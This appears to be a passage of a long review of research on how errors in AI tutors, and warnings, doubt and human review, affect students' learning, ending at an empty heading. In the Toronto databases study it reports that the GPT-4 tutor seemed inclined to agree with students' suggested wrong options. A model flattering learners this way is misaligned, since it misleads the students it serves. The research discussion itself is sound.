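Kumar and colleagues conclude only that certain types of error may do less harm than people had thought. The caution is sensible, because an explanation that teaches a false rule for brackets doesn't teach a sound method. The learners in the trial by Steinbach and colleagues may have met both this type of error and errors in explanations whose method was sound, and the researchers call for work that separates the two.

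### Right answers and repeated questions

It is unclear from the abstract whether the wrong feedback still showed the right final answer. If it did, a learner who had written x = 9 and then saw x = 17 beside a faulty explanation would know that 9 was wrong and could work towards 17. If the explanation's steps led to a different answer, the mismatch would also show that the explanation was wrong. Without the right answer, learners would have had to find the error from the steps alone, and the all-errors group's gain would be stronger evidence of careful thought.

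The same question matters for the experiments by Kumar and colleagues. In the first experiment, participants saw each explanation together with the correct answer. If they did in the second too, they could tell that an explanation was wrong when it ended in a different number.

Seeing the test questions twice may have raised scores, but the no-feedback group also saw them twice, so familiarity alone can't explain why two other groups gained more. The effect of familiarity may be small anyway. In the earlier trial of ChatGPT's hints by Pardos and Bhandari, adults who received no hints scored about the same on both tests, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco.

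Repeating the questions limits what a gain can show. A learner might remember how to solve one equation but fail on another with a minus sign before the bracket. The evidence from Kumar and colleagues is stronger on this point, because their test used new questions and the faulty explanations still compared well with answers alone. Repetition therefore probably does not fully explain the main finding of Steinbach and colleagues, though that finding may overstate how widely learners could apply what they had learned.

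### Why the mixed group did not clearly gain

The mixed group was the only feedback group without a significant gain, though it should have finished between the error-free and all-errors groups if errors simply reduced learning. The most likely reason is chance. If learning gains vary between learners with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, a difference between two groups of 63 must reach about 9 points to be significant. Suppose the error-free and all-errors groups each gained 10 points more than the no-feedback group, and the mixed group gained 7 points more. Only the first two results would be significant, but the 3-point difference between the mixed group and the other two feedback groups could easily be chance.

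The abstract doesn't directly compare the mixed group's learning gain with those of the other feedback groups, so it doesn't establish that half-wrong feedback is worse than feedback that is always wrong.

Mixed feedback may, however, be especially hard to learn from because it gives people less reason to become suspicious. Suppose a learner has a 15% chance of noticing each error, which was the reporting rate in the statistics study. The chance of noticing at least one error is then 1 − 0.85¹², or about 86%, over twelve faulty texts, and about 62% over six. A learner who catches one error may start checking everything, but in the mixed group the next correct text could restore some trust. A learner might also read the right rule for brackets on one problem and a wrong one on the next, with no way to tell which is right.

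If this explanation is right, the trial is much less reassuring about real tutors. Current tutors make errors in far fewer than half their replies, so their students would get even less warning than the mixed group did. Noticing errors would help students most with tutors that are too unreliable for schools to use.

### Studying examples that are known to be wrong

Mathematics teachers sometimes show wrong solutions on purpose, and this can work well. *Using example problems to improve student learning in algebra* (Booth, Lange and colleagues, 2013) reports two classroom experiments with the Algebra I Cognitive Tutor, an intelligent tutoring system. The researchers combined the tutor's guided practice with correct and incorrect worked examples, and prompted students to explain them. For instance, students might see 3(x − 4) turned into 3x − 4 and have to explain what the imaginary student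 who wrote it had misunderstood.

Richey, Andres-Bray and colleagues (2019) review this and similar research in *More confusion and frustration, better learning*. They report that wrong examples have improved students' understanding of concepts and their ability to handle unfamiliar kinds of problem, but not their performance on problems similar to those they had practised. This makes it harder to explain the gain in the feedback trial by the same process, because the trial's test repeated the same questions.

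In *Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system* (2012), Adams, McLaren and colleagues studied 208 middle school students learning about decimals. One group had to identify, explain and correct a fictional student's errors, which reflected common misconceptions. The other group solved equivalent problems and received feedback. The group that corrected errors did better, but only on a delayed test.

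Unlike students with a faulty tutor, these students knew the work was wrong. They had no reason to trust the fictional student, and the exercise had them find and fix the mistake. A student whose tutor makes the same mistake must first suspect an error in something the tutor presents as help. Research on wrong examples therefore supports the idea that people can learn by working on an error, but it gives little reason to think they will find one unprompted.

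The benefit of studying errors may depend on students' prior knowledge, even when they know which examples are wrong. Richey and colleagues describe an experiment by Große and Renkl in which a mixture of correct and wrong examples helped students with high prior knowledge solve unfamiliar problems. Students with little prior knowledge did worse with the mixture than with correct examples alone. In an experiment by Durkin and Rittle-Johnson, students had more support while comparing correct and incorrect examples, and prior knowledge made no difference. A beginner with a faulty tutor is closer to the students in the first experiment, who had less support.

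The same research casts doubt on confusion as a sign of useful effort. Richey and colleagues reanalysed records of students learning decimals, using software to infer from their actions when they were confused or frustrated. Students who worked on wrong examples showed more of both and did better on the delayed test. But across all students, those who were more confused and frustrated tended to score lower. The researchers conclude that students learned more from wrong examples despite the confusion.

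Other studies in their review found that confusion helped when it was brief and that people learned from contradictory information only if it confused them. The higher confusion in the all-errors group could therefore have helped, hindered or made no difference. How long the confusion lasted and whether the learners resolved it would be more informative than its average level.

Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, cite Booth and colleagues and Steinbach and colleagues for the view that errors are not inherently harmful and that their effect depends on how learners engage with them. This reading is reasonable, but it combines two different situations. Booth and colleagues built engagement with the errors into the task, which a tutor can't do for an error it hasn't detected.

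### Why the statistics learners did worse

The studies of mathematics feedback and the statistics chatbot differ in so many ways that both results could be right.

| | Steinbach and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Help | Feedback on twelve set problems | A chatbot that learners consulted when they chose |
| Errors | In none, half or all of the feedback texts | A specific false statement on the topic being practised |
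| Comparison | No feedback | A chatbot without errors |
| Outcome | Gain between two tests | Accuracy on practice problems |
| Groups | Random | Partly non-random |

The studies probably conflict largely because they compared wrong feedback with different things. Wrong feedback can be worse than correct feedback but better than none, as Kumar and colleagues found when their comparison group saw only the answers. The practice scores in the statistics study don't show how people would have done without a chatbot. With only the textbook and a search engine, they might well have scored above the 25% to 30% seen with the faulty chatbot, which would mean the faulty chatbot left them worse off than no chatbot.

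The type of error is likely to matter just as much. The statistics chatbot's errors concerned the topic being practised. A false definition of the median affects every problem about medians, while a slip such as 5 + 12 = 18 affects one answer. In a talk about their research, Kumar's co-author Jake Hofman drew a similar contrast with a separate experiment, in which people used GPT-3.5 to choose between cars. When a reply contained a wrong number, they mostly failed to notice and often made the wrong choice. Their choice depended on that number, whereas the answer to a new mathematics question doesn't depend on the arithmetic in an earlier explanation.

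Some types of error are also easier to notice than others. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), on feedback in statistics education, cites earlier work which found that feedback was especially harmful when it called a student's wrong answer correct, because students had more trouble detecting the mistake. A student can at least question an explanation that ends in an implausible number. The learners in the feedback trial rated feedback with more errors as less accurate, so some of them evidently noticed problems. In their later work, Li and colleagues note that people who learn from chatbots often engage only shallowly, the opposite of the deeper thought that Steinbach and colleagues propose.

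The difference between practice and test scores could matter if learners recover from an error once the chatbot is gone. Neither study followed learners for long enough to find out whether they do, and Steinbach and colleagues call for research on long-term effects. The decimal experiment suggests that an immediate test can miss a benefit. Such a test could also miss harm if learners later forget their doubts about a false rule but still remember the rule.

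Assignment in the statistics study wasn't fully random, but that can't explain the whole disagreement, because the randomised trial with medical students by Teng and colleagues also found that misleading explanations caused harm.

### An experiment that could decide between the explanations

One experiment could test most of these explanations at once by varying the type of error and whether learners know about it. All learners would practise the same problems and find out whether each answer was right. One group would get no explanation, and another would get correct explanations. The other four groups would get faulty ones:

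| | Learners know there is an error | Learners don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip in a sound method | Group 3 | Group 4 |
| False rule | Group 5 | Group 6 |

The explanations would stop before the final answer, so nobody could memorise it or use it to detect an error. Researchers would record practice scores, time and any errors learners pointed out. They would then test everyone without help on new questions, on the same day and again a week later.

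If people learn by noticing errors and thinking harder, learners who are warned about the errors should gain more than those who aren't. Among the unwarned learners, those who find errors themselves should gain the most, even after adjusting for what they knew beforehand. If people mainly learn the method from the correct parts, arithmetic slips should do little damage with or without a warning, while hidden false rules should do a lot. If the errors harm only practice, the groups with hidden errors should do poorly while they have the explanations but catch up on the tests.

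With 175 learners in each of the six groups, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.3 standard deviations between any two groups. The total of 1,050 learners is smaller than the number Kumar and colleagues recruited for their first experiment. Recruiting adults would be safer, since the researchers would wait a week before correcting the false rule given to some participants.

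The group with hidden false rules would be the most informative about real tutors, because beginners struggle to detect that type of error. If even those learners did better a week later than the group with no explanation, that would be much stronger evidence that a tutor's errors do little lasting harm.

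## Whether warnings, expressed doubt and shorter replies help learners

A developer who can't remove a tutor's errors can still have it warn students that it makes mistakes, express doubt in its replies, or keep them short enough to check. These changes are easy to make, and researchers have tried all of them with students. So far, the effects on students' behaviour are clearer than the effects on their learning.

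### Shorter replies and constant doubt

Li and colleagues found that statistics learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's error. In a later study, published in April 2026, they tested two possible remedies with learners studying a science or technology subject. One chatbot was less wordy, and another always expressed uncertainty.

Learners with the less wordy chatbot were better at detecting errors that involved a logical fallacy. To see why, suppose a chatbot writes, "Normal distributions are symmetric, and this distribution is symmetric, so it is normal." The conclusion doesn't follow, because the distribution of a fair die's rolls is symmetric but not normal. A short reply shows the premises and the conclusion side by side, while a long one may separate them with a definition, a formula and some encouragement.

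Shorter replies probably do less to help learners notice a false fact, such as a wrong definition of the median, because learners need an outside source to discover the mistake, and the shorter replies did not lead them to use other resources more. Shorter replies could also hide some errors. If a tutor goes from x − 12 = 5 to x = 18, a student who sees both lines can find the slip, but one who sees only "x = 18" has to substitute it back into the equation.

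Constant expressions of doubt led learners to adopt fewer of the chatbot's incorrect replies, but had mixed effects on learning. A learner who rejects a wrong formula avoids one mistake but still doesn't have the right one. If the doubt also discourages the learner from using correct replies, the lost help could cancel out the benefit. Li and colleagues conclude that expressions of doubt need to be more credible, and that learners need a way to stay engaged when they stop using the chatbot.

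The study's abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and it doesn't report how often learners rejected correct replies. As in the team's earlier study, the groups were not fully randomized. The results are a reason to test shorter replies further, but a developer can't use them to estimate how much improvement to expect.

### A warning about a tutor that made no errors

Nagashima and colleagues tested a simple warning on 252 seventh-graders, aged 12 and 13, at a school in Tokyo in autumn 2025. The students practised solving pairs of linear equations with an intelligent tutoring system for 15 minutes in each of two lessons. A cartoon fox called Maddox gave them hints and feedback.

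A pop-up appeared each of the three times the system introduced a new solution method. In each of seven classes, 12 randomly chosen students saw a warning that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance. The other students saw only a request to read Maddox's messages carefully. Both groups saw a pop-up, so the comparison isolates the effect of mentioning mistakes.

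| Average per problem-solving step | Warned | Not warned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints requested | 1.09 | 0.75 | .02 |
| Errors | 0.49 | 0.46 | .61 |
| Time spent (unit not stated) | 1.60 | 1.36 | .39 |

The warned students asked for 45% more hints, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The researchers tested three outcomes, and a common correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below .017, so the result is only suggestive.

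Nagashima and colleagues suggest that the warned students asked for more hints because they wanted to clarify feedback they didn't fully trust, or because the warning made them more aware of their own uncertainty. They also acknowledge that asking for more hints doesn't always show careful thought, since students sometimes click through hints to get to the answer. The warned students made no fewer errors, so there is no sign that the extra hints helped.

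The experiment could not show whether the warning helped students detect errors, because Maddox made none. Its hints came from hand-written rules, and both groups used the same system. The researchers tested students before and after the practice, but many missed the second test because classes were cancelled, and the researchers did not report the scores.

Students who ask a language-model tutor for more hints could also see more errors. If 5% of hints were wrong, students who asked for hints at the warned group's rate would see between five and six wrong hints over 100 steps, compared with about four at the other group's rate. The extra hints would be useful if a second hint contradicted a wrong first one and the student noticed, but this has not yet been tested.

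### Disclaimers in a databases course

An older experiment at the University of Toronto, reported by Bo, Kumar and colleagues in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, used a tutor that did make mistakes. In March and April 2024, 199 students on an upper-year databases course answered a question about locking protocols, the rules that stop simultaneous users from corrupting a database. They could select any of five options. They then consulted a GPT-4 tutor and could revise their answers.

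The researchers divided students into six groups. Before the chat, two groups saw the tutor's full instructions, two saw a short summary of its goals, and two saw an unrelated text. In one group of each pair, the tutor's replies ended with a disclaimer, such as a reminder to verify the information because the tutor might not know the full context.

The tutor's advice on this question was often poor. On average, students' marks fell by 0.10 out of 1 after they consulted it, while their confidence in their answers rose by 0.94 on a seven-point scale. One of the options was "None of these", and students tended to ask about the options one at a time, as in "is option c correct?" The researchers think GPT-4 was inclined to agree, which would make it especially unhelpful when a student suggested a wrong option.

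| Measure | Disclaimer | No disclaimer | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in score (out of 1) | −0.05 | −0.14 | .06 |
| Selections changed | 1.04 | 1.26 | .19 |
| Words per student message | 26.0 | 22.0 | .03 |

Students who saw disclaimers lost fewer marks than those who did not, but the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Bo and colleagues still conclude that disclaimers improved performance and recommend them as a low-effort measure. The clearest effect was that students wrote longer messages. The researchers suggest the disclaimers may have prompted students to explain their questions more fully, which could help a tutor give a better answer.

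The difference in scores, if it is real, could mean that students became better at recognising wrong advice, or just that they became more reluctant to change their answers. Such reluctance raises scores when a tutor is mostly wrong but lowers them when it is mostly right. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed a second question on which the tutor gave good advice.

Showing students the tutor's full instructions did not protect their scores, though their confidence rose less than that of students who had read the unrelated text. Much better models have since replaced GPT-4, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest as a test of a tutor, but students' tendency to trust confident replies has probably changed less than the models have.

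### How many right replies a constant warning costs

A warning that appears on every reply doesn't show learners which replies are wrong. Suppose, as an invented example, that a tutor gives 100 replies, 95 right and 5 wrong, and a learner who can't tell them apart accepts 90% of each. A constant warning might then lower acceptance to 70% for right and wrong replies alike.

| Invented example | No warning | Constant warning | Increase |
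|---|---|---|---|
| Right replies rejected (of 95) | 9.5 | 28.5 | 19 |
| Wrong replies rejected (of 5) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

The warning makes the learner reject one more wrong reply and 19 more right ones. The size of the drop in acceptance doesn't affect this ratio. If *e* is the share of replies that are wrong and *d* is the drop in acceptance, then for each reply

extra right replies rejected / extra wrong replies rejected = (1 − *e*) × *d* / (*e* × *d*) = (1 − *e*) / *e*

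The ratio of correct to wrong replies is 19 to 1 when one reply in 20 is wrong, and about 719 to 1 at the error rate human tutors found in LearnLM's drafts (about one in 720). In many experiments, half the advice is wrong, so the ratio is 1 to 1. These experiments can therefore make a constant warning look far more useful than it would be with an accurate tutor.

Rejecting a correct reply doesn't always harm the learner. A student who doubts a correct rule and tests it with a number may lose a minute but understand the rule better. The harm is greater for a beginner who can't check the reply and gives up on the problem or goes back to the wrong method that led them to ask for help.

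The effect of a constant warning may also fade. In the example, a learner who checked every reply would find 19 right for each one wrong, and might reasonably decide that checking isn't worth the effort. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, call this alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unfounded. They expect disclaimers to work best with new users or in short interactions, such as with a tutor that students use only occasionally. The Toronto students used their tutor for one assignment and the Tokyo students practised for half an hour, so neither experiment could show what happens over a school year.

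### Warnings that lead people to check

The arithmetic assumes that a warning makes people stricter without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Bo, Wan and Anderson found one case in which a constant disclaimer seems to have improved that ability. They asked 400 online workers to answer two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the law school admission test, and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. People answered on their own, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers made right and wrong advice equally common on the logic questions.

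On the logic questions, people who saw a disclaimer followed more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice than people who saw the advice alone. The disclaimer did not help in this way when people estimated how many beans were in a jar. A likely reason is that people can check advice on an LSAT question against its text but can't count beans hidden behind other beans.

If that explanation is right, a warning should help most when students have a way to check the reply. But the evidence comes from only two logic questions, and using the advice better did not significantly raise people's final accuracy. Across all groups, accuracy rose from 36.0% before the advice to 46.1% after it. It would have reached 62.1% if people had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice.

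The researchers also tested advice that led up to an answer without stating it, as tutors do when they give hints. This made people better at resisting wrong advice on both tasks, but they took significantly longer, and on the jars they also made less use of good advice by one measure. A tutor that withholds answers may therefore protect students somewhat from its own errors, because they have to work through the last step themselves. This would protect them less if the error were in the method, since a student could carry out the last step correctly and still get a wrong answer.

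### Doubt that follows the chance of error

A warning is more informative if it appears on a larger share of wrong replies than of right ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tutor flags 10 of its 100 replies as doubtful, including four of the five wrong ones and six right ones. The learner's acceptance falls from 90% to 40% for flagged replies and stays at 90% for the rest. Compared with having no warning, the learner rejects two more wrong replies and three more right ones. With the constant warning, the learner rejected half as many extra wrong replies and more than six times as many extra right ones.

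The benefit depends on how well the flags pick out errors. If the tutor placed its ten flags at random, they would fall on an average of 9.5 right replies and 0.5 wrong ones, and the ratio would again be 19 to 1. Even good flags leave a risk, because a learner may assume that unflagged replies are correct and accept the one unflagged error more readily than they would without flags.

Adults solving logic puzzles responded strongly to confidence labels on the advice they received. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 puzzles and advice from a scripted "AI" that was right half the time. Each piece of advice carried a label of high, medium or low confidence. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice when right answers were labelled high confidence and wrong ones low confidence, but by 2 points when the labels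 were reversed.

Confidence labels did harm when they did not match the accuracy of the advice. People were more likely to give up a correct answer for wrong advice if it was labelled high confidence. When they started with a wrong answer and received correct advice labelled low confidence, they rejected the advice more often than they accepted it. A tutor that often sounds unsure of correct explanations could therefore leave students with their original mistakes.

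The 20-point gain is probably close to a best case, because Fregosi and colleagues knew which answers were wrong and chose the labels to match. The matched and mismatched labels also appeared on different puzzles, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the gain. A real tutor has to estimate its own chance of error. It could solve a problem several times and express doubt when its answers differ, but this would miss errors it makes every time, as majority voting does.

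The effect also depends on how uncertainty is shown. Bo, Wan and Anderson highlighted words that GPT-4o had given a low probability, with the strongest colour for words below about 37%. Of their three methods, this had the least effect on people's reliance on the advice. A word's probability is an unreliable sign of error, because a model may give a low probability to "so" when "therefore" would fit equally well, and a high probability to a false rule it has learned firmly. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment on AI-assisted decisions, marking uncertainty in individual words made people agree with the AI more often. Marking it in the relations between statements made people less likely to click links or search the web, apparently because they relied on the marks instead.

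Expressing doubt in plain words may work better than highlighting. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) describes a "calibration gap" between a model's internal confidence in an answer and people's confidence in it after reading the reply. UC Irvine (2025) reports that people generally overestimate how accurate models are, and that wording that expresses uncertainty can help them judge accuracy better. A tutor might write "I'm fairly sure the sign changes here, but test it with a number," which tells the student what to doubt and how to check it.

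No published test seems to have given learners a tutor whose expressed doubt rose and fell with its real chance of error. Researchers on Saarland University's *Fallible AI tutoring* project, at the laboratory behind the Tokyo experiment, are preparing a similar test by building a language-model learning platform on which they can vary both the tutor's accuracy and the confidence it expresses. If they vary the two independently, they could find out whether doubt helps only when it is accurate, or whether any doubt makes students monitor their own learning more closely.

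### How students explain mistakes they notice

A student who notices a tutor's mistake may not be more careful with the next reply. Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026), in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, observed how 27 introductory computer science students reacted to a tutor's mistakes. In text chats, the students practised describing short pieces of Python code in English. They believed one session was with a human tutor and the other with an AI, but the same researcher wrote the replies in both.

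Students reported ten clear mistakes, five for each supposed tutor. In four cases the tutor called a correct answer wrong, in three it misunderstood a question or answered it incorrectly, and in three it set a problem that was too easy. Students thought less of the tutor after a mistake, but they usually explained it away or played it down, especially if the tutor admitted and corrected it.

Two students excused the tutor's mistakes based on whether they thought it was an AI or a human. One wrote that some code copied a list without its non-string values, when it actually removed the strings. The supposed AI accepted this answer, and the student discovered the error only when the tutor showed sample answers. The student said the tutor's mistake was to be expected because AI doesn't remember much. The other student's supposedly human tutor rejected a correct answer and then withdrew the rejection,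 and the student said that humans make mistakes.

The first excuse could be more harmful with a real language-model tutor. A student who blames an error on forgetfulness may keep trusting the tutor's understanding of the subject, even if the error came from a misconception that the tutor will repeat. A general belief that AI makes mistakes also did not help this student find the error. The student found it only because the tutor supplied correct answers for comparison.

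The study is small. Nearly all the students expected an A or a B in their course, so they may have felt less threatened by a mistake than weaker students would. The researcher who played the tutor also analysed the interviews. The mistakes may have been easier to understand and forgive than a language model's because a person made them. Vu and colleagues found no consistent difference between reactions to the two supposed tutors, but ten mistakes are too few to rule out a difference.

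The Toronto students were less forgiving of a tutor whose errors affected their answers to an assignment. About 46% expressed disappointment with it, while 42% were positive. Inaccurate or inconsistent answers were a major complaint. One student wrote of being unsure what to believe after the tutor corrected itself. Admitting an error may therefore restore trust only if the student can see why the correction is right.

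None of those students mentioned the disclaimers in their comments. Many wanted to know how accurate the tutor was, and some asked for a percentage confidence on each answer or for references to the course material. Others preferred not to check the answers at all, and one wanted a guarantee that students would not lose marks because of the tutor's mistakes. A warning leaves students to find the errors themselves, whereas a human reviewer can catch some of them before students see the reply.

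## What happened in school and test-preparation trials

A developer can also try to stop errors before students see them by giving the tutor correct solutions, having a person review each reply, or choosing a model that makes few mistakes. Three trials that measured learning used different safeguards. In a Turkish high school, one version of a chatbot had the solutions and another did not. In five British schools, teachers reviewed every message. In a trial of preparation for the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools, the tutors wrote their own lessons and answer keys.

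### A chatbot with and without the solutions

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey. In autumn 2023, about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 each had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised and then took an exam without notes or laptops. Every exam problem tested nearly the same idea as a practice problem.

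The researchers assigned each class to one of three kinds of practice. The control group had only its notes and textbook. A second group also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that used GPT-4. Its prompt contained the practice problem and an instruction to help as a tutor. The third group had GPT Tutor, which used GPT-4 with a longer prompt. For each problem, teachers had added to the prompt at least one correct solution, common student mistakes and advice on responding to them. The prompt also included an instruction to give hints rather than the answer.

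| Group | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

(The scores for the two chatbot groups are the control group's average plus the estimated effect of the chatbot.)

Students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group in practice and 17% lower on the exam. Students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher than the control group in practice but about the same on the exam. The margin of error for GPT Tutor's exam result runs from about 3 percentage points worse to 2 points better, so GPT Tutor seems to have avoided most of the harm without clearly improving exam scores.

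The students didn't realise this. Those who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam than they would have without it.

### Separating the errors from the copying

GPT Base could have lowered exam scores by teaching students false methods through its errors, or by letting them copy its answers and learn little from the practice. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the working-paper version of the study, investigates which mattered more.

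GPT Base was sent the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It answered correctly 51% of the time. In 42% of attempts its approach was wrong, and in another 8% its approach was right but its arithmetic was wrong. It made far more errors on some problems than on others.

The researchers then estimated how the effect of each chatbot varied with these error rates. For GPT Base, their results give these changes from the control group, in percentage points:

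practice = 36.2 − 44.8 × L − 49.2 × A

exam = −3.5 − 2.9 × L − 9.9 × A

Here L is the share of the ten attempts in which GPT-4 used a wrong approach, and A is the share in which it made only an arithmetic mistake. The exam formula uses the error rates on the matching practice problem. The next table applies these formulas, and the equivalent ones for GPT Tutor, to two extreme cases.

| Group | How GPT-4 did on the practice problem without a solution | Change in practice score | Change in exam score |
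|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | Always right | +36.2 | −3.5 |
| GPT Base | Approach always wrong | −8.6 | −6.4 |
| GPT Tutor | Always right | +33.7 | +2.9 |
| GPT Tutor | Approach always wrong | +35.9 | −5.7 |

Errors greatly affected practice scores. When GPT-4 could solve a problem, students gained about as much from GPT Base as from GPT Tutor. When its approach was always wrong, students with GPT Base scored almost 9 points lower than students with no AI. The GPT Base students had a textbook and the practice counted towards their grades, yet many evidently wrote down the wrong answer. Supplying GPT Tutor with the solutions removed this problem, and it helped students about equally in both cases.

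The errors explain much less of the fall in exam scores. At GPT-4's average error rates, the exam formula gives a drop of 5.5 points, and 3.5 of those points would remain if GPT-4 had made no errors. This split is uncertain because the margin of error on the term for wrong approaches runs from a loss of 4.5 points to a gain of 2, so errors could have caused most of the drop.

The results for GPT Tutor make that less likely. Students who used it also did worse on exam questions that matched problems GPT-4 couldn't solve unaided, even though their tutor had the correct solution. Something else about those problems, such as how well a hint could prepare students for them, may have lowered scores in both groups. On exam questions that matched problems GPT-4 always got right, students with GPT Base still did about 6 points worse than students with GPT Tutor, so errors can't explain that gap.

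Bastani and colleagues conclude that copying was the main cause. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the vast majority of students with GPT Base asked for the answer and copied it without fully understanding the material. Copying may have limited the harm from false explanations, because a student who takes only "x = 9" from a reply doesn't learn the faulty method that produced it.

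This evidence is indirect. The researchers could not randomly choose which problems GPT-4 would get wrong, and those problems may have differed from the others in ways that also affected students. GPT Tutor also combined two changes: the model was given the solutions, and it withheld answers from students. Testing a third chatbot that had the solutions but still gave answers on request would have separated the effects of these changes. Judging by the figures, its users would probably have done very well on the practice problems and still lost marks on the exam.

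GPT-4's successors would solve far more than half of these problems, so students practicing with a plain chatbot would probably score much higher today. But if copying caused most of the harm, a more accurate chatbot wouldn't prevent it and would give students even more reason to copy.

### How far a supplied solution can help

Bastani and colleagues probably overstate the effect of the teachers' additions when they write that these ensure GPT-4 "does not provide incorrect feedback". GPT-4 also had the lecturer's solutions when it wrote feedback on the statistics exam in Munich, and 7% of its texts still contained an error. However, the steady practice scores with GPT Tutor suggest that the solutions prevented most of the errors that mattered for solving the set problems.

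However, accurate help didn't raise exam scores. KQED's *An AI tutor helped Harvard students learn more physics in less time* describes a tutor that improved learning, and notes that other developers had given their tutors answer keys. The tutor's developer, Gregory Kestin, attributes its success to how it taught. Its prompt instructed it to write no more than a few sentences at a time, give away only one step per message and encourage students to try a problem before seeing the answer. GPT Tutor also withheld answers, so withholding them can't be the whole explanation. The two trials also differed in students, subject and comparison group.

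### Teachers who reviewed every message

The British trial used both supplied solutions and human review. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, which Google and Eedi published in December 2025, describes seven weeks of lessons with 165 pupils at five secondary schools. The platform offered help when a pupil got the first question on a topic wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to receive a written hint about their mistake and 74 to chat with a tutor. Each chat then went at random to either a human tutor or LearnLM, whose drafts a human tutor checked.

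The 17 tutors were all qualified teachers who alternated between tutoring and checking. They had to be willing to send every message as their own. They sent 74.4% of LearnLM's drafts unchanged, or 76.4% counting drafts in which they changed only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji.

A later check of the changed drafts found five factual errors:

- One draft misquoted a pupil's answer about the highest common factor of 6 and 9.
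- One said that a pupil had chosen "Certain" when the pupil had chosen "Impossible".
- One gave the value of a pupil's chosen option as 0.3 when it was 0.5.
- One asked for "three numbers" when there were two.
- One contained the Chinese word for "triangle".

In most of these drafts, LearnLM lost track of the conversation, even though its prompt included the correct answer. None of the drafts contained a false mathematical rule.

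The tutors changed far more drafts for reasons other than factual errors. In 44.3% of the edits, they adjusted the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had found the answer. Another 19.5% changed the tone. About a third clarified the facts or context of a message. For example, LearnLM drafted a question asking a pupil reading a graph what subtracting 0 from 20 meant, and the tutor instead asked how many students were in the class. LearnLM's question might have confused the pupil, but it wasn't false, and the researchers did not count such drafts as factual errors.

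### What the pupils learned

| Help after a mistake | Right on second attempt | Resolved the misconception | Right on first question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with human review | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |
| Random guessing | 33.3% | 66.7% | 25.0% |

The rates for resolved misconceptions look high partly because the test was easy to pass. After getting help, a pupil could retry the same question once and then make two attempts at a new one, and a single right answer counted as resolving the misconception. Each question had four options, so a pupil who guessed, without repeating an option that had already failed, would have a 2/3 chance of passing (1 − 2/3 × 3/4 × 2/3).

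The first question on the next topic is a better test of learning because pupils answered it without help. Pupils tutored by LearnLM with review did 5.5 percentage points better than those with a human tutor alone, but the plausible range runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The researchers estimated a 93.6% chance that LearnLM with review was better. Both kinds of tutoring probably worked better than the written hints, although the evidence for human tutors alone was weaker on this measure.

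People had written the hints in advance for each wrong option, so the hints contained none of the errors a language model makes in conversation. Pupils still learned less from them than from LearnLM's reviewed messages. A correct explanation helps less if the pupil can't ask about it, so a dialogue can be worth some risk of error.

### What human review does and doesn't show

The trial supports using LearnLM with a human tutor who checks every message, but it doesn't show how well LearnLM would teach alone. The human tutors changed a quarter of the drafts, and some of those changes may have kept frustrated pupils from giving up. The tutors corrected all five known errors before pupils saw them, so the trial provides no evidence about how LearnLM's errors affect learners.

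The count of five errors doesn't include any errors in the drafts that tutors approved. Experts could have checked for these by reading a small random sample. If they had read 300 approved drafts and found no errors, the error rate among approved drafts would very probably be below 1%. Reading all 2,691 would have given a nearly complete count.

The researchers also couldn't measure the effect of learning from one kind of tutor for months, because the same pupil could have LearnLM in one session and a human tutor in the next. Some tutors said they had picked up new ways of questioning from LearnLM. If they used these when tutoring alone, the human tutoring in the trial may have been better than usual, which would make LearnLM's advantage look smaller.

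### Tutors without an outside check

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested tutors with no teacher to review their messages. In summer 2026, adults took a 27-question practice GRE test in either mathematics or verbal reasoning, had an hour of tutoring, and then took a second test of matching difficulty. The analysis covers 2,469 sessions by 2,383 people, most of them aged 18 to 24. Participants received $50 per session.

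In 2,139 of the sessions, a language model tutored the learner by text. Each half of the study used 13 AI tutors, ranging from small, cheap models to GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 5. Human experts tutored by video in 140 sessions. In the other 190, the control group watched educational videos unrelated to the GRE. Everyone also spent about five minutes reviewing their mistakes on the first test.

The AI tutors had the first test and its correct answers for reference, but they planned the lessons and wrote the new practice problems and answer keys themselves. The prompt told them to solve each problem before using it, so the same model that might have made a mistake was also checking for it.

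After adjustment for starting scores, AI tutoring raised scores by 6.2 percentage points more than the control videos did, and human tutoring raised them by 7.0 points more. The AI tutors' advantage over the videos equals between one and two extra correct answers out of 27.

### What "equivalent" means in StudentBench

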